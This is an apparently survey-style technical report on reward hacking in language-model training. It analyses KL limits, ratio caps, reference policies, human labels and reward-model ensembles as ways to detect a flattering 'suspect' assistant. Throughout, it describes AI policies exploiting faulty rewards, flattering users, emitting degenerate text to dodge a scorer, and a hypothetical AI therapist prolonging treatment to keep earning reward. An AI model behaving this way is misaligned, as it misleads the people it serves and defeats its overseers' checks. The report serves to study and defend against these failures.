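A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a limit on every ratio, because KL is an average and a rare response contributes little to it. The trained assistant's divergence from its reference is 0.33. At that divergence, a response that the reference gives once in a million times could rise to about 3.5%. A ratio cap of 1.2 would keep it to at most 1.2 in a million. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a KL limit keeps exploits rare only if the limit is tight and the reference rarely produces them.

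The cap also has to apply to whole responses. If each token may be up to 1.1 times as likely as under the reference, a 100-token response may be almost 14,000 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove a related result, that good coverage of individual steps isn't enough when learning from comparisons of whole sequences.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a common procedure, a reward model picks one of $n$ responses drawn from the reference, so no response can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference. This cap gives real protection with a few draws but very little with 512. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that the loss from reward-model errors can grow with the square root of $n$, even while the win rate against the reference, as scored by the same reward model, approaches 100%.

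### How much depends on the choice

So far the reference has been a policy that was honest half the time. Suppose the designers instead pick another earlier model that was honest 10% of the time, flattering 85% and vague 5%, while the suspect policy stays the same. For each reference, the table gives the suspect policy's extracted rewards with $\beta = 1$ and the closest policy that stays within a cap of 1.2.

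| Response | Suspect policy | Reward, first reference | Capped, first reference | Reward, second reference | Capped, second reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.20 | −0.92 | 0.495 | +0.69 | 0.120 |
| Flattering | 0.79 | +0.68 | 0.480 | −0.07 | 0.869 |
| Vague | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.025 | −1.61 | 0.011 |

An assistant that flatters people four times out of five appears to prefer honesty when it is compared with the second reference. Both columns are correct, because an extracted reward describes how the policy differs from the reference, and this policy is less honest than the first reference but more honest than the second. Anyone who reads the reward as the policy's goal needs a reason to think that the reference was neutral.

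The cap does worse because enforcing it makes the assistant less honest than it was. Flattery was so common in the second reference that its limit exceeds 100% and so has no effect, while honesty is limited to 12%. Expected harm is still guaranteed to be at most 1.2 times the reference's, but that can be a lot of harm if the reference is very harmful.

Barla and colleagues produced a similar failure in a small simulation with three actions. The comparison data consisted mostly of the best action, so there was plenty of evidence in its favour, but the reference policy picked one of the worse actions 99.95% of the time. χ²PO discounts reward estimates for actions that are rare under the reference, so it chose a worse action despite that evidence. The ensemble's uncertainty is based on the comparisons instead, and it found the best action once it had enough data.

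### Where closeness to a reference fails

Even when the reference is good, a policy can stay close to it on average and still exploit a faulty reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large ones are common enough, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference, but are no more useful than the reference.

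Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy that behaves like the reference 99% of the time and gives responses scoring above 1,000 the other 1% raises its average score by at least about 10, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08. Moving a hundred-thousandth of the probability to responses scoring above a million raises the average by at least as much, with a divergence of 0.00015. If the chance of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, either change produces a divergence of about 10, which is large enough for the KL penalty to discourage it.

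A ratio cap would block both moves, since the seemingly smaller one makes some responses ten million times as likely and the other makes them ten thousand times as likely. This fault can arise with separate reward models but not with an extracted reward. Any response with an extracted reward above $t$ is at least $e^{t/\beta}$ times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference, so together such responses can make up at most $e^{-t/\beta}$ of the reference's output. An extracted reward can satisfy this bound and still favour flattery.

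Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and mostly found tails that looked light. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They prove that a weaker KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily useful behaviour if errors are light-tailed and independent of how useful a response is. But they doubt that real errors are independent, and their 2024 tests of two small models are weak evidence about the reward models in use now.

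The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. It must be heavy enough to make the exploit unattractive but light enough to keep real improvements worthwhile, and sometimes no weight does both. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four small grid worlds. In each, the researchers trained a safe policy, one that exploited a faulty reward, and one that pursued the true reward. They then looked for any penalty weight that would rank the policy pursuing the true reward above the other two, using the KL divergence between the situations that the policies visit. In two of the four worlds, no such weight existed in any of the ten runs. In another, one existed in none or in 40% of the runs, depending on how the policies chose actions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same problem,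 in which staying close to a mediocre reference limits performance, while loosening the penalty lets the reward's errors affect the policy again.

Some engineers loosen this constraint by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that $k$ rounds of this should in theory have the same result as one round with a penalty $k$ times weaker. In the paper's experiment, the reward model's scores roughly matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher than in a single round, so replacing the reference may help training. However, the cap's guarantee holds only if the designer keeps the original reference. With $C = 1.2$ and a new reference each time, flattery could rise from 40% to 48%, 58%, 69% and then 83%, which is more than the suspect policy's share.

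### Flaws that the reference shares

The remaining failure is the most serious for a suspect policy, because the reference may already have had the fault. Dividing the optimal probabilities of two responses gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this to point out that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference, which one is favored depends only on the reward, including its errors. More important for this report, when two responses earn the same reward, which one is favored depends only on the reference.

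*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies the second case to automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose the reference policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and a wrong but accepted answer 10% of the time. Wrong answers are then a fifth of the accepted ones. They are still a fifth at the optimum, however strong the KL penalty is, so neither the penalty nor more training towards that optimum can remove the fault.

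Real training doesn't reach that optimum and can end up on either side of it. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

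This happens because the problems share the network's parameters. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own parameters. A mistake that earns reward on only a few prompts therefore tends to die out, while one that earns reward on most prompts can spread. Flattery is probably the second kind, since people may reward praise for any draft they submit.

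## Held-out human labels as a test of the extracted reward

Comparing the suspect policy with the reference policy won't expose flattery if the reference policy already flattered people, but asking people which responses they prefer might. If the extracted reward matched what people want, it would predict their choices between any two responses, and a modest number of fresh judgements can show that its predictions are wrong.

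### A test with 100 comparisons

With the first reference policy, the flattering assistant's extracted reward was −0.92 for honesty and +0.68 for flattery. The Bradley–Terry model turns these numbers into a prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write it directly in terms of the two policies:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_0(y_1|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_0(y_2|x)}\right]\right).$$

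With $\beta = 1$, the difference between honesty and flattery is −1.60, so people should prefer the honest assessment only 17% of the time.

Suppose the designers show both assessments to 100 people, and 70 prefer the honest one. The usual 95% interval for a proportion $p$ from $n$ answers is $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here runs from 61% to 79%. This refutes the prediction of 17%. Changing $\beta$ wouldn't make the extracted reward fit these answers, since with any positive $\beta$ it predicts that fewer than half would choose the honest assessment.

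The designers can now be pessimistic about a reward that comes from people. At the cautious end of the interval, 61% prefer honesty, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.61/0.39) = 0.45$. Tilting the reference policy by that amount gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{honest})}{\pi(\text{flattering})} = \frac{0.50}{0.40}\,e^{0.45} \approx 2.$$

The new policy favours honesty over flattery by about 2 to 1, whereas the suspect policy favours flattery by about 4 to 1. The table shows results for other sample sizes with the same split of opinion.

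| Comparisons | Prefer honesty | 95% interval | Honesty to flattery, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 42% to 98% | 0.9 to 1 |
| 100 | 70 | 61% to 79% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67% to 73% | 2.6 to 1 |

Ten comparisons are enough to reject the extracted reward. If people really preferred honesty only 17% of the time, the chance of seven or more out of ten choosing it would be less than 1 in 3,000. But ten are too few to repair the policy, because the cautious estimate still allows that most people prefer flattery. Finding a replacement reward can therefore take many more comparisons than rejecting the extracted one.

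The labels have to be new. Direct preference optimisation fits the implied reward to its training labels, so agreement with those labels is weak evidence. The designers' choice of labellers also matters. If the assistant learned to flatter because writers liked praise for their drafts, another hundred writers judging responses to their own drafts may well prefer flattery too, and the extracted reward would pass the test. Editors who have read the drafts but didn't write them would probably be better judges.

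### A wrong goal or a bad extraction

When people's choices contradict an extracted reward, the policy may have the wrong goal, or the researcher may have extracted the wrong reward. To tell which, the researcher can also check the reward against fresh responses from the policy. If the reward predicts what the policy favours but not what people favour, that is evidence that the policy has the wrong goal. If it predicts neither, the extraction probably failed.

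A reward computed with the log-ratio formula fits the policy automatically. Audits of language models often use a simpler reward, such as a weighted sum of text features, and that reward can fail both checks.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a reward of this kind in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to be less toxic. They then paired outputs from before and after training, and fitted a linear layer on top of a frozen language model to score the later outputs higher. They report that the extracted rewards predict human preferences with up to 85% accuracy.

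That figure measures how well the extracted reward sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic, which is narrower than its name suggests. The researchers compared the reward's sorting with the comments' labels, not with people's choices between two answers. The test set had 250 comments of each kind. The table gives the share of comments each reward sorted correctly, including rewards extracted from models whose toxicity training had gone badly.

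| Model | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, good training | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410M, good training | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |
| 70M, poor training | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 410M, poor training | 18.4% | 97.6% | 58.0% |

The main text gives higher figures for the well-trained models, 84% and 89%, which don't match these test results.

The bottom two rows are the most useful for judging a suspect policy, because the extraction method produced a reward for the badly trained models too, and the labels showed that this reward was nearly useless. When Joselowitz and colleagues trained a fresh 70M model on the reward extracted from well-trained models, the probability of a toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but it rose to 16.5% when they used the reward from badly trained ones.

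Even so, this was an easy case. The badly trained models had hardly changed during training, so they had failed to learn a good goal rather than learned a bad one. The labels also weren't fully independent, because the researchers used the same collection of comments to train the models.

### A classifier in place of people

The same experiment offers some evidence about whether a model can replace human judges. Joselowitz and colleagues treated a toxicity classifier as the true reward during training. The classifier disagreed with the reward extracted from the well-trained 410M model on 28% of the test comments, and in just over half of those cases the dataset's labels agreed with the extracted reward. A researcher who had only the classifier would have counted every disagreement as an error in the extraction.

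Bou and colleagues used a classifier "in place of human annotators" when they built their Alignment Auditor. They tested the auditor on seven models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The classifier supplied the reward for training each model and was later the standard for judging the reward that the auditor inferred. In a second task, about helpfulness, they used another reward model for both purposes.

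Bou and colleagues split the pairs of completions, one from the trained model and one from its baseline, into five rounds. Each round started from the distribution over rewards that the previous round had produced. They measured the distribution's spread by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the log-determinant was −196 with a single round and −897 after five, but accuracy hardly changed. The inferred reward ranked the trained model's completion above the baseline's in 76.0% of pairs with a single round and 75.2% with five.

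The extra rounds did matter when the researchers optimised the reward. A fresh model trained on the average reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". When they used the estimates from later rounds, the completions were fluent and stayed on topic. A toxicity score can't show what is wrong with "Edit. And" because it isn't toxic, but anyone who reads it can see the problem.

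The later estimates were better because they described the trained model's goal more accurately, and in this experiment that goal was good. If the researchers had trained the model to insult people, more rounds would have made the auditor just as certain of a reward function that favors insults.

### Learning from the pairs that the reward gets wrong

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to improve the extraction itself. Most pairs are easy to rank, so a researcher learns little from them about where the policy draws its distinctions. Their method selects "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It trains a second component of the reward on only these pairs, with a wider margin required between the two scores in each pair.

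The researchers used 20,000 pairs for each model and tested the result on 10,000 comments from Jigsaw, a collection that people had labelled for toxicity. The new method was right on 82.5% of the comments and a standard method on 77.0%. Both were right on 7,245 comments, only the new method on 1,001, and only the standard one on 457. When the researchers retrained a model on the extracted rewards, about 6% of its outputs were toxic with the new method and 9% with the standard one. With the classifier that had served as the true reward, the figure was 4%.

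Another of their measures is less favourable. It shifts and rescales the extracted and true scores to make them comparable, then adds up the differences. The result is 0 if the scores match perfectly and can't exceed 2.

| Method | Max-margin version | Max-entropy version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard extraction | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Failures found without labels | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Failures found with ground-truth labels | 0.67 | 0.63 |

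According to the text, the version without labels has the lowest error, but in the table it has the highest. Only the versions with ground-truth labels came closer to the true scores than standard extraction. A likely reason is that forcing close pairs apart helps sort comments into two groups but distorts how much better one comment is than another. This distortion matters a lot for pessimism because a lower bound depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

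Patel and colleagues also prove that their stricter requirements leave fewer rewards in the feasible set. Any added requirement, even a mistaken one, can shrink the set, and it may remove the rewards closest to what people want.

All three audits used models that researchers had deliberately trained towards a goal they approved of, so recovering the model's goal was the same as finding a good reward. A harder test would start with a model that had learned a goal people reject and check whether the labels reveal it.

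### When labellers disagree

If 70 out of 100 people choose honesty, each person might choose it 70% of the time, or 70 people might always choose honesty and 30 always choose flattery. Distinguishing these cases requires several comparisons from each person.

If there really are two groups, someone has to decide whose preferences count. Liu, Shi and Sun list several possible targets, including the average preference, a particular subgroup's preferences, a separate reward for each person, and a compromise that is robust to the differences. Pessimism doesn't remove the need to choose, because a planner that maximised the smaller of the two groups' gains over the reference policy would keep that policy's balance between honesty and flattery, whereas one that maximised the average gain would become more honest.

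Disagreement also affects how much evidence the labels provide. Suppose the 100 comparisons came from ten people, each of whom gave the same answer ten times. The designers would then have only ten independent answers, and the right interval would be 42% to 98%. The apparently solid preference for honesty would no longer justify a cautious change.

Some labellers are also more careful or better informed than others. A common way to model this gives each labeller a reliability $k$:

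$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(k\,[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big).$$

A labeller with $k = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative $k$ tends to choose the worse response. Suppose half of the labellers choose at random and the other half have $k = 1$. If 70% of all choices favour honesty, the labellers with $k = 1$ must choose it 90% of the time. The reward difference is then 2.2, whereas pooling everyone's answers would give 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the corresponding policy would favour honesty by about 11 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

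*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates reliability and reward together, and lets $k$ depend on information about the labeller, such as demographics. One of the datasets it discusses has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, so large differences between labellers are likely.

The estimation needs an assumption that can't come from the labels. Reversing the sign of every labeller's $k$ and of every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Labels that favour honesty could therefore come from good judges in a world where honesty is better, or from perverse judges in a world where flattery is better. Liu, Lu and Sun avoid this ambiguity by assuming that part of the reliability function is known in advance. In practice, designers need some reason outside the comparisons to believe that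 their labellers are competent.

With that, the usual form of pessimism works. The paper derives a confidence interval for each response's reward and picks the candidate with the highest lower bound. The expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many labels should halve it.

### Where to spend the labels

Human judgements are expensive, so it helps to choose comparisons carefully. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that people choose the first response. A comparison that splits people evenly gives about five times as much information as an otherwise similar one where 95% agree.

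That rule helps to measure a reward, but a designer mainly wants to know which policy to use, and a lot of uncertainty about the reward doesn't affect that choice. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two aims. Their method fits several rewards to the existing labels and finds the best policy for each. It then picks two policies whose outcomes would be especially hard to rank, simulates both in a learned model of the environment, and collects a label for which outcome is better.

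The researchers counted the labels needed to get within 20 points of the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Ask where the preference is most uncertain | Ask about the plausibly best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 |
| Sepsis treatment simulation | 642 | 225 |

This method also uses pessimism. While collecting labels, the planner avoids simulated situations that the existing data covers poorly, but it looks for outcomes whose reward is uncertain so that people can label them. When it finally chooses a policy, it subtracts penalties for both kinds of uncertainty.

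For a suspect assistant, the obvious comparison is between a response from the suspect policy and one from its reference. Asking people to label only the pairs that differ in honesty would save many labels, because in the running example both responses would be of the same type 42% of the time.

A researcher could also use uncertainty about the extracted reward to choose which prompts to label. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect them from the completions. The variance of the extracted reward ranked an example with keywords above one without them 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for the toxicity classifier's score, which is close to chance. The variance is therefore good for finding unusual inputs, but it would be much less useful for finding flattery, because the extracted reward for flattery can be high with very little variance.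 Some labels should therefore go to responses that look ordinary.

### Rare cases and hard questions

Even a well-designed sample leaves most situations unexamined. If people check 300 randomly chosen responses and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of bad responses is about 1%. A policy that does something harmful once in 10,000 responses would pass that check 97% of the time, and would do something harmful about 100 times in a million uses.

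Labels from familiar situations can also fail to distinguish goals that lead to different behaviour only in new situations. In the coin game, people watching the training levels would approve of the character's behaviour whichever goal it was pursuing. A single judgement about a level with the coin on the left would distinguish the goals, but only if someone thought to move the coin there.

Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours responses that score well, whether or not they resemble the sample. The fragments in Bou and colleagues' first-round experiment, such as "Edit. And", are an example. Comparisons between ordinary completions had not trained the reward to penalise them. Designers can collect new labels after each round of training so that people judge the policy's current responses.

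More labels don't help if people can't tell which answer is right. Suppose most labellers believe that thorough reheating makes old rice safe. They will prefer the wrong answer to the question about rice, and asking 10,000 of them instead of 100 will only narrow the interval around the wrong preference. The interval measures the error from asking a limited number of people, not the mistakes they share. A food safety specialist could correct this mistake, but for some questions no available judge may know the answer, and labels will then mostly measure which response sounds more convincing.

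### Preferring something as a means

People can also judge correctly and still mislead whoever interprets their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly concludes she likes them will keep serving her vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

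They show how bad the result can be in an environment with three states. The agent begins in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, with a reward of $-1$, and then a goal with a large reward $M$. After the goal, it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely, receiving $-1$ each time.

Take $M = 20$ and suppose that an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in ten. The best policy always moves on and earns about 1.6 per step on average. Now suppose people compare single moves, and judge each by the rewards they expect to follow. They will favour a move to the intermediate state, because the goal comes next. A standard method assumes that they judge only the immediate reward, and with unlimited comparisons it learns the following values, up to a constant:

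| State | True reward | Reward learned from people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 15.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.4 |

Under the learned reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 15.8 per step, while continuing to the goal and starting again averages 2.9. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward leads to this worst case whenever $M$ is above a fairly low threshold, about 1.1 in this example.

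Held-out labels wouldn't catch the error, because it lies in the assumption about what people's choices between moves mean. The learned reward predicts those choices perfectly, so any number of new comparisons of the same kind would confirm it.

The same thing could happen with the assistant that reviews drafts. Editors may prefer an honest list of faults because they expect it to lead to a better text, but an assistant that learned to value the list itself might keep finding faults in a text that was already good. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar risk for a hypothetical AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Professional therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion briefly at first and then for longer. A system that learned to value the brief exercises could repeat them forever, because a cured patient would stop coming and the system would get no more reward.

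In a 2018 experiment, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* needed to cross a ladder to reach a key, but its learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, so it got stuck there.

Showing people longer stretches of behaviour helps only partly. The stretches they compare then include more of the true reward, but their choices still depend on what they expect to happen afterwards, so the learned reward mixes the true reward with those expectations. Even a small error can mislead the agent. If it leaves the common state only once in a hundred attempts, it will stay in the intermediate state even when the learned reward there is just a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

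## Separate reward models as a check

Designers can't ask people about every response an assistant might give, so they usually train a reward model on a limited set of human judgements and use it to score the rest. They could also use this model to check an extracted reward. If the reward model scores honest assessments above flattering ones and the extracted reward does the opposite, at least one of them is wrong. But the reward model is another neural network, often with much the same origins as the suspect policy, and the check does little good if both make the same mistakes.

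### What makes a reward model separate

A reward model can differ from the suspect policy in its data, its starting network and its training objective. It also matters whether the designers optimised the policy against the reward model.

The data matters most, because new judgements carry new information about what people want, unless they come from the same praise-loving writers as before.

The starting network also holds some information about people's values, and another developer's network may have absorbed different values. But engineers typically build the reward model by adding a layer that outputs a score to the same fine-tuned network as the policy, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes. A different training objective adds no information about what people want and only changes how the network extends the same judgements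 to new responses.

A reward model is much less useful as a check on a policy that was optimised against it. Suppose training reached the exact optimum for the reward model's score $r$ with the usual KL penalty. By the extraction formula, the reward extracted from the policy is then $r$ plus a constant for each prompt. The two rank every pair of responses to the same prompt identically, even if $r$ rewards only praise. If the rankings differ, the designers learn that training failed to give the policy the goal that $r$ expresses, but not whether $r$ was right.

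### The same labels with a different scorer

A dedicated scorer might at least make better use of the labels than a reward computed from a policy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two on equal terms. They trained both kinds of scorer from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The only difference was how each computes the reward. The implicit scorers use the familiar log-ratio, and the explicit ones use

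$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y),$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the hidden representation, the list of numbers in which the network encodes the prompt and response together, and $u$ is a learned list of weights.

In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit scorers both learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit scorers still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit scorers got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

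One-word responses show where the difference comes from. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No". The loss depends on the difference between the two words' log-probabilities, so if the hidden representations stay fixed, training changes only the output weights for "Yes" and "No". The log-probability difference between "Sure" and "Nope" stays as it was in the reference policy, so their implicit rewards are equal and accuracy on them stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit scorer can do better because the representation of "Sure" probably resembles that of "Yes". With longer responses, the implicit reward of a good paraphrase can fall, because raising one word's probability lowers the probability of other words that could fill the same place in a sentence.

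Razin and colleagues then used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and larger sets of comparisons. The table shows the share of pairs each kind of scorer ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | More of the same | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
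| Mathematics | More of the same | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models did better with new wording, but the implicit ones did clearly better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, so a separate reward model isn't always a safe upgrade. Razin and colleagues leave the mathematics and code result for future work.

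They did rule out one popular explanation of the gap, that an implicit scorer has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of scorer to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit scorer told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, but it couldn't generate any valid routes.

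Dedicated reward models also did better in a less controlled comparison. On the benchmark in *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of one Llama model averaged 55.4, while four dedicated reward models averaged between 61.9 and 70.0. The models also differed in their training data, so the gap may have other causes.

For the flattering assistant, these results suggest that an extracted reward could be high for "a superb draft" and low for "really strong work", even if people's choices had favoured praise in general. A separate reward model would probably score the two phrases similarly. But if it learned from the same choices, it would also extend the preference for praise to new phrases more reliably than the extracted reward. Using a separate model can therefore reduce sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't correct a wrong preference in the labels.

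### What disagreement leaves out

The usual way to be pessimistic with reward models is to train several and lower a response's score where they disagree. The formula $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ does this if $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their scores. The method relies on the models making different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out what happens when they share some mistakes.

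Write the error of scorer $j$ as $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the scorers and $u_j$ belongs to that scorer alone. Suppose there are five scorers, each with an error variance of 1, and any two have errors with a correlation of 0.6. Then $c$ has variance 0.6 and each $u_j$ has variance 0.4. Averaging the scores shrinks only the individual part:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = 0.6 + \frac{0.4}{5} = 0.68.$$

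Twenty scorers would reduce the variance to 0.62, and adding more could never reduce it below 0.6. Five scorers reduce the variance about as much as one and a half independent ones would.

Designers can't see these errors, only how far the scores differ from one another, and the common error moves all five scores together. The visible variance therefore averages 0.4. (Afrin and Shihab divide by five instead of four, which gives 0.32.) An engineer who assumed the scorers were independent would divide 0.4 by five and put the error variance of the average at 0.08, less than an eighth of the true figure.

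Pessimism based on disagreement can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose all five scorers learned from the same writers, who liked praise:

| Response | Five scores | Average | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9, 1.6, 0.4, 1.3, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Flattering | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.93 |

The scorers agree about flattery and differ about honesty, so the cautious score widens flattery's lead from 1.0 to about 1.4.

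Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the scorers share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if you add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract the same amount from every scorer's error, all the scores stay the same. For example, if every scorer gives flattery about 2, flattery could be worth 2, or it could be worth nothing and every scorer could be overrating it by 2. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as human labels from another source, or assumptions about the scorers' errors.

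### Scorers that start from the same network

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence that scorers share mistakes. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each language model into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons.

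The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of many responses. The other models scored its picks lower than it did, but those built on the same pretrained network as the first model scored them higher than the rest did. Reward models that shared a pretrained network tended to overrate the same responses, and the effect persisted in larger models.

This made groups of reward models with different pretraining more useful. Reward models chose among summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared each choice with the starting policy's summary. It rated the choice higher 85.3% of the time on average when a single reward model chose, 87.3% when the choice was based on the average score of five models with the same pretraining, and 90% when the five had different pretraining.

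Even in the mixed groups, every scorer sometimes rewarded the same bad habits. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with a mixed group, the share of answers containing lists rose to about half, though only about 8% of responses in the human comparisons contained them. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that scorers tend to disagree about borderline cases close to their training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it.

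They detected more cases where further optimisation made the responses worse when the judge was a separate language model that wasn't trained on the scorers' comparisons. Their larger reward model, which was trained on those comparisons, detected fewer.

Some of the biases that reward models share come from the pretrained network they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma with prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained networks and in reward models that the researchers trained on identical preference data.

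*RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, apart from any effect of their training data. A scorer built on the suspect policy's starting network may therefore favour the policy's responses partly because of how that network writes. Extraction subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities, which removes preferences that the suspect policy inherited, but a scorer built on the same network can reintroduce them.

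### How far a search can exploit the shared part

An average error of zero is little comfort if a system searches for the responses with the largest errors. Afrin and Shihab study a system that generates $K$ responses and returns the one with the highest average score. If the errors of the average have tails no heavier than a bell curve with variance $v$, and there is no offset common to all responses, then the score of the chosen response exceeds its true quality by at most

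$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the $K$ responses, is at most twice that. For the five scorers above, the limits on overstatement are as follows, in standard deviations of one scorer's error.

| Scorers | Variance $v$ | Best of 16 | Best of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 2.35 | 3.53 |
| Five, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.94 | 2.91 |
| Unlimited number, correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 2.74 |
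| Five, independent | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.58 |

Five independent scorers give a far better guarantee than any number of correlated ones. But the guaranteed limits on overstatement and loss of quality are loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors, overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five real reward models on school mathematics problems, using up to 32 answers per problem from a small language model. Using all five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overstatement. Pessimistic rules, such as taking the lowest of the five scores, picked correct answers about as often as the plain average did. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

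Measuring the shared error directly is hard because it requires an outside measure of quality, and any random error in that measure looks exactly like an error common to all the scorers. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, so that only the scorers' own errors contribute to both comparisons. They used this method to build a certificate that bounds the loss from searching. With 80 mathematics problems, the certificate was too imprecise to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

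Finding two suitable measures may be even harder for a task like reviewing drafts. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned scorers from different model families as possible outside measures. The scorers' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one scorer must have ranked the open-ended responses poorly.

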